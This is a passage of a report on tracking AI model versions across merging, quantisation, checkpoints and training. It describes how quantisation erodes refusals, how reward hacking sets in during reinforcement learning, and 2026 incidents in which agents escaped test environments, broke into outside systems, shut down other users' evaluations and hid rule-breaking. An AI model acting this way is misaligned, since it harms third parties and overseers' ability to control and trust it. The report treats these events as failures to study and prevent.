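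How much of one parent's behaviour a merged model keeps depends on the other parent. Zhou and Rodolà merged adapters that showed emergent misalignment. An equal merge of an adapter trained on reckless medical advice and one trained on risky financial advice kept 95 percent of the broad misalignment on a Qwen model and 92 percent on a Llama model. When the second adapter was harmless, the merge kept 1 percent or less.

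Merging reduced the broad misalignment more than it reduced the bad advice the adapter had learned to give. When the harmless adapter made up 40 percent of the Qwen merge, only 10 percent of the broad misalignment remained, but the model still gave bad medical advice 37 percent as often as before. Such a merge could easily pass a test made up of general questions. The developer would have to check what each parent was trained on to know to ask medical questions too.

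Merging can also cause one safety skill to displace another. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned one copy of a small Gemma model to grade how harmful a medical request is and another to refuse harmful requests. The first copy graded 77.0 percent of requests correctly, and the second refused 88.0 percent of attacks. With each of the four merging methods, the merged model still refused 81 to 85 percent of attacks, but its grading accuracy fell below 13 percent, worse than guessing among the four grades. Testing only on attacks would have missed this loss. The refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as the grading training, and it largely overwrote the grading skill.

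Merging a model with its own earlier version can make it safer or less safe. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), merging a fine-tuned chat model with the original chat model reduced the harmful answers that fine-tuning had introduced. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), merging chat models back towards their pre-trained bases lowered their scores on a test of toxic language, while their scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed. According to the paper, such a merge adds no new risk because the base is already public. That reasoning doesn't apply to a company that keeps its base private, so the result gives such a company a reason to test the merge.

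### Averaging checkpoints within one run

Developers also merge checkpoints from a single training run. Late in a run, each update moves the weights slightly too far in one direction or another, and averaging several checkpoints cancels some of this noise. *WSM* (2025) shows that averaging has a similar effect to gradually lowering the learning rate, and notes that large developers already merge checkpoints this way.

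*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes checkpoint averaging as a routine step. During pre-training on 25 trillion tokens, the team repeatedly averaged recent checkpoints over three different spans and kept the best of the three, which let them judge the model's quality without a separate run at a lower learning rate. The base model they chose for post-training was also an average of checkpoints, spanning 500 billion tokens of training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports only small improvements, mostly in German, from several ways of averaging the last checkpoints.

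An averaged checkpoint has weights that never occurred during the training run, so its hash will not match any file in the training log. A developer that tries three averages at each of 1,000 saved checkpoints creates 3,000 more files, most of which it will delete within days. Automatic logging is enough for those. For the one that goes on to post-training, the developer should record which checkpoints went into it and in what proportions, and should test that file instead of the nearest checkpoint.

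### Quantised copies

Most models lose almost nothing at 8 bits, although the Llama model in the Finnish hospital study was an exception. The loss at 4 bits is usually measurable but modest. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured the loss at both levels on three small chat models, using the probability that each quantised copy gave to the original model's answers to harmless questions.

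Kaya also tested refusals in two ways. In the first, the model had to continue a reply complying with a harmful request, given its first eight tokens. In the second, it received 400 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and wrote each reply from the beginning.

| Model | Loss of probability per token, 8 bits | Same loss, 4 bits | Change in harmful continuations, 4 bits | Change in compliance with jailbreaks, 4 bits |
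| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Under 0.1% | 13% | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Under 0.1% | 4% | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.2% | 13% | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only two of the changes in refusals, +6.2 and −10.3, were statistically clear. The 4-bit Qwen2.5 was easier to push into harmful answers. Measured by human labels, its harmful answers rose by 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. The 4-bit Llama complied with fewer jailbreaks but also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Llama had lost the least probability of the three, so a developer checking only for lost capability would have had little reason to expect the largest change from it.

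To find the cause, Kaya altered the weights by the same amount as quantisation had, but in random patterns. On average, these changes had almost no effect on refusals. When Kaya instead applied the real rounding errors at half strength, Llama's compliance fell by 5.8 points, a little over half the full change. The effect depended on the particular set of rounding errors, which differs between quantisation methods. A popular 4-bit format from the program llama.cpp changed neither model's refusals significantly. A registry entry should therefore give the exact method and settings as well as the file's hash, because "Heron, 4-bit" is not precise enough.

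Such a check needs to count the changes in each direction, because a few changed answers don't show that a copy has become less safe. In the first test, between 65 and 93 percent of the 8-bit copies' replies differed from the original's, and between 3 and 10 percent changed from harmful to harmless or the reverse. The overall rates barely moved because these changes mostly cancelled out. The original Llama and its 4-bit copy got different verdicts on 67 of the 400 jailbreak prompts. Only the original complied on 54 of these and only the copy on 13, a far larger imbalance than chance would produce.

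Work on medical models also found that capability and safety need separate tests. Of the models tested in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B held up best at 4 bits on one medical exam, but its refusals of harmful medical requests fell the most, by 17.8 percent. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites similar cases of quantised models that lost some of their safety training but still predicted text well. Attackers can also design a model to behave well at full precision and badly once someone quantises it.

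The experiments on refusals suggest that a quantised copy could be more dangerous than the original, even though Pacchiardi and colleagues expect quantisation mostly to make a model perform worse. Those experiments used small models, and larger ones tend to tolerate quantisation better, so the changes in a frontier model may be smaller. Heron's developer could afford to compare refusals on a few hundred prompts for every quantised copy it deploys.

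### Why lineage needs a graph

Suppose Heron's developer merges the coding and contract-law fine-tunes and calls the result Heron 1.1. It makes a 4-bit copy, then uses Heron 1.1's answers to train a student that starts from a smaller base called Wren. The developer would need to record these links:

| Model | Made from | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heron 1.1 | Coding fine-tune | Merge, half the weight |
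| Heron 1.1 | Contract-law fine-tune | Merge, half the weight |
| Heron 1.1, 4-bit | Heron 1.1 | Quantisation |
| Wren student | Wren base | Starting weights |
| Wren student | Heron 1.1 | Training data |

A list of versions (Heron 1.0, Heron 1.1, Heron 1.1 4-bit) would leave out the Wren student and not show which fine-tunes went into the merge. The links between models form a directed graph, in which a model can have any number of parents and descendants. If the developer later finds security flaws in the coding fine-tune's training data, it can follow the links forward from that fine-tune to Heron 1.1, its 4-bit copy and the Wren student.

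Merged models need to be recorded in a graph rather than a family tree, because a tree allows each model only one parent. Some lineage-recovery tools have this limit. MoTHer, for example, builds what *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* describes as a minimum spanning tree, in which every model except the first has a single parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) kept only the most-downloaded parent of each merge on Hugging Face, to avoid inflating its counts by including a merge once for every parent. That is sensible for statistics, but if Heron's developer recorded only the contract-law fine-tune as the parent of Heron 1.1, a search from the faulty coding fine-tune would miss it. In a graph, Heron 1.1 has one record linked to both parents, so it is counted once and can be found from either.

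An investigator can sometimes recover the proportions in which models were merged, even if nobody recorded them. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) uses a small sample of each model's weights as a fingerprint. Most merging methods add the parents' weights in fixed proportions, so the merged model's fingerprint is nearly the sum of its parents' fingerprints in the same proportions. For one published merge, the tool recovered the proportions to within 0.011. But it needs the parents' fingerprints, and more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face document no parent.

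Heron's developer would still have to test all three models it found, because a link between two models shows only that a fault could have passed from one to the other. The 4-bit copy probably has whatever fault Heron 1.1 has. Heron 1.1 may have much less of the fault than the coding fine-tune, since half of its weight comes from a harmless parent, and the Wren student may have none of it.

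## Measurements of intermediate checkpoints

Lineage is easy to record within a single training run because each checkpoint descends from the one before it. Differences in capability or behavior between checkpoints are harder to determine, and a developer saves too many checkpoints to test them all fully. Most companies keep their intermediate checkpoints private, so the evidence on these differences comes mainly from a few families of open models.

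### How capability rises during a run

Pythia was one of the first model families built for studying training. *Pythia* (2023) reports that no earlier family combined public intermediate checkpoints, the same data order for every model, and a way to link each checkpoint to the exact data it was trained on. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, closely spaced for the first 512 steps and then 1,000 steps apart. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) used them to study simple skills, such as following "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". Models of different sizes tended to learn each skill after training on about the same number of tokens.

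Harder skills can rise very unevenly. *How2Everything* (2026) gives scores on a test of how-to instructions for checkpoints of two OLMo 2 models:

| Checkpoint | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of pre-training | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.56 | 2.61 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 4.74 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 7.10 |
| 40% | 0.96 | 7.66 |
| 60% | 1.51 | 8.39 |
| 80% | 1.49 | 8.84 |
| 100% | 1.59 | 10.43 |
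| After mid-training | 6.39 | 22.29 |
| After post-training | 5.96 | 27.36 |

The larger model made about two thirds of its pre-training gain in the first fifth of the run. Mid-training then more than doubled its score while adding less than 4 percent to the token count. The smaller model barely improved until mid-training.

K2-V2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, went through four mid-training stages. *K2-V2* (2025) gives its scores, in percent, after each one:

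| Checkpoint | Tokens so far | MMLU (knowledge) | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of pre-training | 12.3 trillion | 74.3 | 26.3 | 0.0 |
| Mid-training 1 | 14.0 trillion | 74.4 | 31.3 | 17.6 |
| Mid-training 2 | 14.6 trillion | 73.5 | 27.8 | 25.1 |
| Mid-training 3 | 14.8 trillion | 75.0 | 43.9 | 53.2 |
| Mid-training 4 | 15.0 trillion | 75.2 | 55.1 | 46.9 |

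A developer that tracked only MMLU would have seen almost no change, even though the model went from solving no AIME problems to solving about half. The third stage alone doubled the AIME score using about 1.5 percent of the tokens.

The prompt can reverse the direction of a change. With a standard prompt, K2-V2's score on GSM8K rose from 68.0 to 76.4 percent in the first mid-training stage. With a prompt that asked for structured reasoning, it fell from 78.1 to 60.7 percent in the same stage, then reached 93.6 percent two stages later. Settings can also change scores. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching on its 8-billion-parameter model's thinking mode raises mathematics scores by up to 20 points with no change to the weights. A developer comparing checkpoints therefore has to keep the prompt and settings the same, and preferably try more than one prompt.

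### Sudden gains and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict such an ability. If abilities also appear suddenly during a training run, a developer could test one checkpoint, find no dangerous ability, and miss one that is present in the next checkpoint.

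Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from pass-or-fail scoring. Suppose a correct answer is 10 tokens long and the model has to get every token right. If its chance of getting each token right is p, then

chance of a correct answer = p¹⁰.

Raising p from 50 to 70 percent lifts the score from 0.1 to about 3 percent, and raising it from 70 to 90 percent lifts the score to 35 percent. The model improves by the same amount per token in both steps, but a graph of its test scores would show a sudden leap. When the three researchers rescored published results with smoother measures, many of the leaps disappeared.

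Smooth measures can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options (lower is better). If the right answers are evenly spread across four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25 percent averages 0.75. The second model scores far better, although neither has learned anything about the questions. The paper concludes that some abilities appear only once the pre-training loss falls below a certain level, and that this threshold remains with continuous metrics.

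Researchers have also seen abrupt changes within single runs. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Olsson and colleagues' analysis of 34 models, in which every model with more than one layer suddenly became better at using earlier text to predict later text after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Earlier text reduced loss by less than 0.15 before the change and by about 0.4 after it. The public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B would probably not show such a change clearly, because the first one after the start of training comes at 4.2 billion tokens.

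The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, reported jumps. It is still unclear which jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

A developer can act without settling that question. If Heron's success rate on complete cyberattacks rises from 3 to 35 percent, the danger has grown sharply even if its accuracy at each step rose smoothly. The developer can watch per-step accuracy for early warning and use the success rate to decide how much protection the model needs.

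Small jumps are harder to interpret because scores also fluctuate during training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that MMLU scores fluctuated by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated MMLU on the same finished models, the scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. Most of the movement between checkpoints therefore seems to come from the changing weights, so adding questions would probably not help much.

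*Physics of Language Models* had to average scores over five checkpoints to separate two runs on another test, ARC-Challenge. Averaging also delays a warning. If a score jumps by 10 points and stays there, the five-checkpoint average rises by only 2 points at each new checkpoint, so it would not pass a 5-point trigger until the third. It would be quicker to treat any single high score as a reason to test that checkpoint and the next one more carefully.

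### The last stretch of pre-training

Near the end of pre-training, developers usually lower the learning rate, a step they call decay or annealing, and often switch to better data. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), loss fell much faster during the decay than during the rest of training.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) compares a model just before and just after a decay that took about 1.3 percent of its training tokens. MMLU rose from 62.5 to 67.1 percent, while two easier tests, HellaSwag and PIQA, fell by less than a point. Mid-training Olmo 3 7B on 100 billion tokens raised its average mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8 and its MMLU score from 62.3 to 66.9. Training on long documents then lowered the mathematics score to 54.4, so the last base checkpoint was not the best at mathematics.

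It is hard to tell how much of these gains comes from the learning rate and how much from the data. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a drop in loss that began when the team changed the learning rate, the data and the length of the training sequences together. The effects of the learning rate and the data can also depend on each other. Meta found that mathematics data at the end of training helped its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but not the 405-billion-parameter one. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) attributes this difference to timing, since the larger model had only about three updates left and its learning rate was almost zero.

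Results from before the decay therefore do not reliably predict how the finished model will perform. In *ArchSpace* (2026), the training run that was ahead before the decay did not always finish ahead.

### When an earlier checkpoint is a better starting point

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pre-training of OLMo-1B. The base model kept improving with more training tokens, but the fine-tuned versions eventually got worse. After the same kind of instruction training, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower than the one from 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to instructions, and about 2 percent lower on a science test. Overall, it did no better than a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

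Springer and colleagues think longer pre-training makes a model's weights more sensitive to change. When they added the same amount of random noise to small models, those with more pre-training lost more of their ability. The benefit of extra pre-training outweighs this loss at first, but eventually the loss is larger. The public OLMo checkpoints also differed in learning rate, so they trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters that all completed their learning-rate decay, and found the same pattern.

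A frontier developer may not face this problem yet. It appeared in OLMo-1B after about 2.5 trillion training tokens, or over 2,000 tokens per parameter, but not in OLMo-7B at 3 trillion, or about 430 per parameter. Heron has been trained on 80 tokens per parameter. But this ratio may not predict the problem reliably, and the problem appeared sooner when the weights were changed more.

Fine-tuning is another reason to keep a checkpoint from before the learning rate decay. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* suggests starting fine-tunes from such a checkpoint instead of the finished base model, and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports better fine-tuned models when pre-training omits the decay. If Heron's developer follows this advice, a checkpoint it never releases could become the parent of many products and would need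 a full record, including its data and test results.

### Changes during reinforcement learning

A model's behavior can change a lot within a single stage of reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 Think 32B after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

| Test | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
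| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Safety | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Safety improved by almost 15 points, but the AlpacaEval score fell by 5. A developer that applied the first model's results to the second would have got both scores wrong, even though the two models came from the same run and training data.

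Reinforcement learning can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to date the onset of reward hacking. The researchers track the gap between the flawed reward used in training and a clean one, and how often a known shortcut appears in high-scoring answers. The onset is the first training step at which both measures, after smoothing, pass set thresholds. Since the result depends on the thresholds, they try 12 pairs and take the most common onset. Models tended to start exploiting a grader's preference for a certain tone or wording early in training, and to start praising their own answers later. Finding no reward hacking early in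 a run therefore doesn't rule it out later.

*SimHack* (2026) recorded each step of 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems. When hacking began depended on the model's initial tendency to cheat, the training settings, and chance. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse, and generating more answers per problem made it start sooner. Two runs from the same starting checkpoint could therefore need different test dates.

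The SimHack method predicts the onset of hacking before the run starts, with a median error of 11.3 percent. If it predicted hacking at step 400, the typical error would be about 45 steps, and Heron's developer might save and test checkpoints more often from step 300. The researchers delayed the onset by 96.6 percent by identifying risky problems and changing the order of problems. The method predicts when hacking becomes detectable, but a model might start cheating in ways that the detector misses.

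### A stolen checkpoint

Weights are valuable to a thief because, as RAND explains, they are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and compute. Much of that investment is already in the file before training ends. Suppose Heron's developer plans to train a successor with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and someone steals the checkpoint saved 80 percent of the way through. To finish the run, the thief would need

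(1 − 0.8) × 5 × 10²⁶ = 10²⁶ FLOP.

Ettinger and colleagues price an Nvidia H100 at $2 an hour. At 50 percent utilisation, the hardware formula from the EU guidelines gives these costs:

| Share of the run complete | Compute left to supply | Cost | Time on 10,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $560 million | 3.2 years |
| 20% | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $450 million | 2.6 years |
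| 50% | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $280 million | 1.6 years |
| 80% | 10²⁶ FLOP | $110 million | 8 months |
| 95% | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $28 million | 2 months |

The thief at 80 percent saves about $450 million and might not need to spend the remaining $110 million. *Agaram 2.5B* notes that if a developer holds the learning rate constant for most of a run, anyone can finish a checkpoint from that period with a short decay. Suppose the thief spends a tenth as much compute as the checkpoint has already used, or 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This costs about $45 million and brings the total to 4.4 × 10²⁶. By the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used,

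thief's loss ÷ planned loss = (4.4 ÷ 5)^(−0.15) ≈ 1.02.

The thief's model would be only about 2 percent worse at predicting text than the one the developer planned. It could be much worse at mathematics or coding, because the thief may lack the high-quality data that the developer saved for the end. The thief would also have to do its own post-training, but would have no trained refusals to remove.

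The advantage shrinks as training methods improve. Another RAND report says that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, anyone could match the finished model from scratch with 10²⁶ FLOP after

8 × log₂(5) ≈ 19 months.

Until then, the 80 percent checkpoint and its backups would need nearly as much protection as the finished weights, even if the developer never meant to use the checkpoint again. The Agaram team had a second machine copy the newest checkpoint about every two hours. At a frontier company, each machine that held such copies would be another place where someone could steal them.

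### When to make a record

A developer could record checkpoints at fixed intervals, when training moves to a new stage, or when a test score jumps. Fixed intervals are the easiest to automate, and developers already need regular checkpoints to recover from faults. The K2-V2 team's software, for example, monitored the loss for long spikes and restarted training from the last regular checkpoint before the spike. After a restart, the developer may have two files for the same step, one from the abandoned branch and one from the run that continued. The record should therefore name the branch as well as the step.

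For security, the developer has to log every file it saves, since a thief can take any of them. But regular intervals are a poor way to choose which files to test. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B are about 4 billion tokens apart and those of Apertus 8B about 210 billion. Olmo 3 7B's mathematics score rose 36 points during mid-training. That entire stage could have fallen between two checkpoints at the wider spacing, while the closer spacing would have produced about 25, far more than the developer would want to assess fully.

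Full assessments are better timed to changes of training stage. The developer knows in advance when it will change the data, learning rate or training method, and most of the large gains in these runs came soon after such a change. Xu and colleagues publish a separate entry for each post-training stage of Apertus 1.5, so outsiders can inspect the model at each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) used stage checkpoints from OLMo and Apertus to track how post-training changed the models.

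Recording checkpoints only when the training stage changes would have missed most of the difference between Olmo 3 and 3.1, and could miss the start of reward hacking. Also recording a checkpoint when test results jump can catch such changes, if the tests are quick enough to run often. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a test that asks a model 2,503 questions covering 183 skills in two to three minutes. Full evaluations use much more compute, and took 10 to 20 percent of the compute that Ettinger and colleagues used to develop their post-training recipe.

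The jump rule detects only what the tests measure, so it is too unreliable to use alone. It works best alongside the other two rules, with automatic logging of every saved checkpoint and a full assessment at each change of stage. During reinforcement learning, the quick tests should be frequent and cover behavior as well as skill.

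## Incidents in which the exact version mattered

In several recent incidents at AI companies, it mattered which version of a model was running. In some, staff had to trace a failure to particular weights. In others, a test result or safety report described a different version from the one people were using.

### The research model in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and a model with no public name that OpenAI describes as an internal-only research model. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to the unnamed model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that this model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents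 involved (each agent is one copy of a model working on one task). METR could not rule out that other models contributed a little.

OpenAI's public *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, covers Sol and two smaller models and rates all three High in cybersecurity. But customers use Sol with filters that block dangerous requests, and the agents in the test ran without them. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. A record of Sol's weights alone would therefore have been a poor guide to what these agents would do.

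The research model had no system card, and only a few staff used it. It was about the same scale as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The incident happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure the model's abilities, which is the evidence a registry entry would need. A developer that tests every promising checkpoint has to contain each one before it knows how capable that checkpoint is.

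OpenAI's public description of the model changed within a week. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it "an even more capable pre-release model". On 28 July, the company said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Both descriptions could fit the same weights, but the first suggests a coming product. METR learned that the model was neither a helpful-only version nor one built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's accounts give no version number or hash, so outsiders can't check whether a later product descends from it.

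It is also unclear whether several checkpoints of the research model took part. OpenAI refers to one model when it describes the attack, but to a "family" of models and their checkpoints when it describes the shutdown. Agents running the research model were already misusing the test environment on 26 June, and related training apparently continued until 25 July, so the June and July agents may have run on different checkpoints. The difference could matter because attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one training run that contributed to the model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply during a contributing run.

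The shutdown took longer than it should have:

| Date in July 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | Found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 23 | Had reports that all work using the research model's family had stopped, and locked the weights |
| 25 | Stopped training and running the research model and its derivatives |
| 28 | Announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype |
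| 29 | Shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been getting little use |

A better list of checkpoints would not have prevented the attack, which ended on 13 July. It could have shortened the nine days between OpenAI's discovery and the last shutdown, if the list had also shown where each checkpoint was running. The responders needed an entry for the model family to decide what to stop, and an entry for each checkpoint to confirm that they had stopped everything.

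A family entry can also be too broad. On 19 July, a different internal model took unauthorised actions inside OpenAI's own systems. It belongs to the same family as Astra, the company's next major model, but OpenAI calls it a distinct model because its post-training was different. That is a fair reason for a separate entry, but anyone assessing Astra would still want to know how much training the two models shared, which a lineage record could show.

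METR's team had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the team estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing a little activity. OpenAI removed some details of the research model's training and use from the published report. The team couldn't question the model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, including for its own researchers.

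METR's investigation did not cover whether the research model had produced, or would have produced, training data for other models. A registry that links models to their teachers could show this. OpenAI now plans to run alignment tests on intermediate checkpoints and on models that it uses only internally or as teachers for distillation. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and test the effect of removing parts of that data.

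### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024.

Before releasing the April version, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and safety, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small group of users, who liked it. But none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good.

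The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, the company had noticed a problem, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could do this because it had kept the earlier version and could identify it. The main gap was a missing test, and a capability cutoff probably wouldn't have helped, since the update mostly changed the model's personality.

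More detailed records of what went into the update might have helped a little. The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The team had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial alone, but as with merged models, those results did not carry over to the combination. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

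The single name was a bigger problem for people outside the company. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it made no advance announcement, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. A researcher who tested "GPT-4o" on 20 April and again on 27 April could have got very different results without knowing why. A dated version name would have given the researcher a likely explanation. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates, list their known limitations, and treat behaviour problems as a reason to delay a launch.

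### Llama 4's leaderboard version

Earlier in the same month, Meta had published a score for one version of a model while releasing the weights of another for download. Its announcement of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 gave a score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score was high enough for second place, but it belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation.

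Meta had disclosed this, though only in small print, and the leaderboard entry had "Experimental" in its name. The two versions therefore had separate records, but many readers thought the score applied to the public model. When LMArena added the public version, it ranked around 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its rules for submissions.

A registry that grouped models only by family would make this mistake easy to repeat, because both versions were Llama 4 Maverick. The simplest remedy is to attach every score to an exact version, identified by the tested file's hash if the weights are public.

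### Earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review, the first it had required before internal use. Anthropic's system card of 7 April describes a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. Nearly all of them, including all of the most severe, involved versions earlier than the final one.

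One early version was asked to escape a test environment and contact a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another was told to stop a single evaluation and took down similar evaluations belonging to every user. In fewer than 0.001 percent of interactions, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic changed the training several times in response and found no clear cover-ups by the final version.

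The company admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. Its automated behaviour tests could not imitate long working sessions on networked computers, where the trouble occurred. Every version of Mythos Preview also looked safer than the older Claude Opus 4.6 in tests of the models' inclinations. The added danger came from Mythos Preview's greater ability and the harder jobs people gave it. Trackers who opened a new record only when behaviour scores got worse would have missed these versions, while a capability cutoff would probably have included them.

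A system card limited to the released weights would have left out nearly all the serious incidents. Anthropic's card includes them and also labels other results that came from earlier versions. For example, one set of outside cybersecurity tests used an early snapshot, and a comparison with competitors' models used a version that Anthropic expected to be less robust than the final one.

The card mostly calls these versions "earlier", so readers can't tell whether one checkpoint caused most of the incidents or several did, or which change in training helped. Numbered, dated versions would make this clearer and help people who keep public records. For example, the headline of AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* attributes the website posts to Claude Mythos Preview, and only the description below specifies an earlier version.

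In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, it found transcripts that the search had missed. They included a January incident involving another early checkpoint, a version of Opus 4.6. To find this incident, Anthropic needed a reliable record of which test runs could reach the internet, not just a separate registry entry for the checkpoint.

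The investigation also shows why a developer should keep old versions in a form that investigators can run. In one incident, an internal research model had stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript, and it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. METR couldn't run this kind of experiment on OpenAI's research model.

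Anthropic also recreated parts of these incidents to compare newer models. In one simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. The rates are uncertain because the newer models said, correctly, that they thought the setting was simulated. Still, the size of the gap between Mythos 5 and 5.1 is a strong reason not to apply one model's alignment results to the other.

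### The missing report for GPT-4.1

OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 family on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It had said the new models beat some of its existing ones on certain tests, particularly in programming. Asked about the omission, a spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

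OpenAI's position is reasonable in principle, because a model can be better at programming than an older one without adding any serious danger. But OpenAI's answer didn't include the evidence for its conclusion, so outsiders couldn't see which earlier assessment was supposed to cover GPT-4.1 or how the new model compared with the one assessed.

A short entry would have answered most of the objection if it had named a more capable model that OpenAI had already assessed, given both models' scores on a few safety and capability tests, and explained any important differences. The EU Code later took the same approach in its "similarly safe or safer" exception.

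In March 2026, outsiders made a similar complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro without knowing what the product name referred to. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) objected that OpenAI's system card covered GPT-5.4 Thinking but not the more expensive Pro. They had noticed the issue after accidentally spending $6,000 to run a biology test on the previous Pro model instead of the Thinking version and getting a markedly higher score. They later added a correction saying that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra computation for each answer.

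If so, the two products can share a model entry but may need separate test results, like GPT-5.5 and its Pro setting. OpenAI had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 on biology, partly because the ordinary version was already close to the High threshold.

### Who chooses and controls the evidence

These cases are public because something went wrong or somebody complained. Companies must also have many checkpoints that were recorded under a vague shared entry, or not recorded at all, and never caused trouble. Without knowing how many, nobody can estimate from these cases how often poor records lead to harm or how much harm better records would prevent. Identifying the useful record is also much easier after an incident than before.

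Anthropic's wider search comes closest to providing a base rate. After finding the missed incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. That suggests such events are rare among test and training runs. But Anthropic counted transcripts rather than model versions, and it judged the severity itself.

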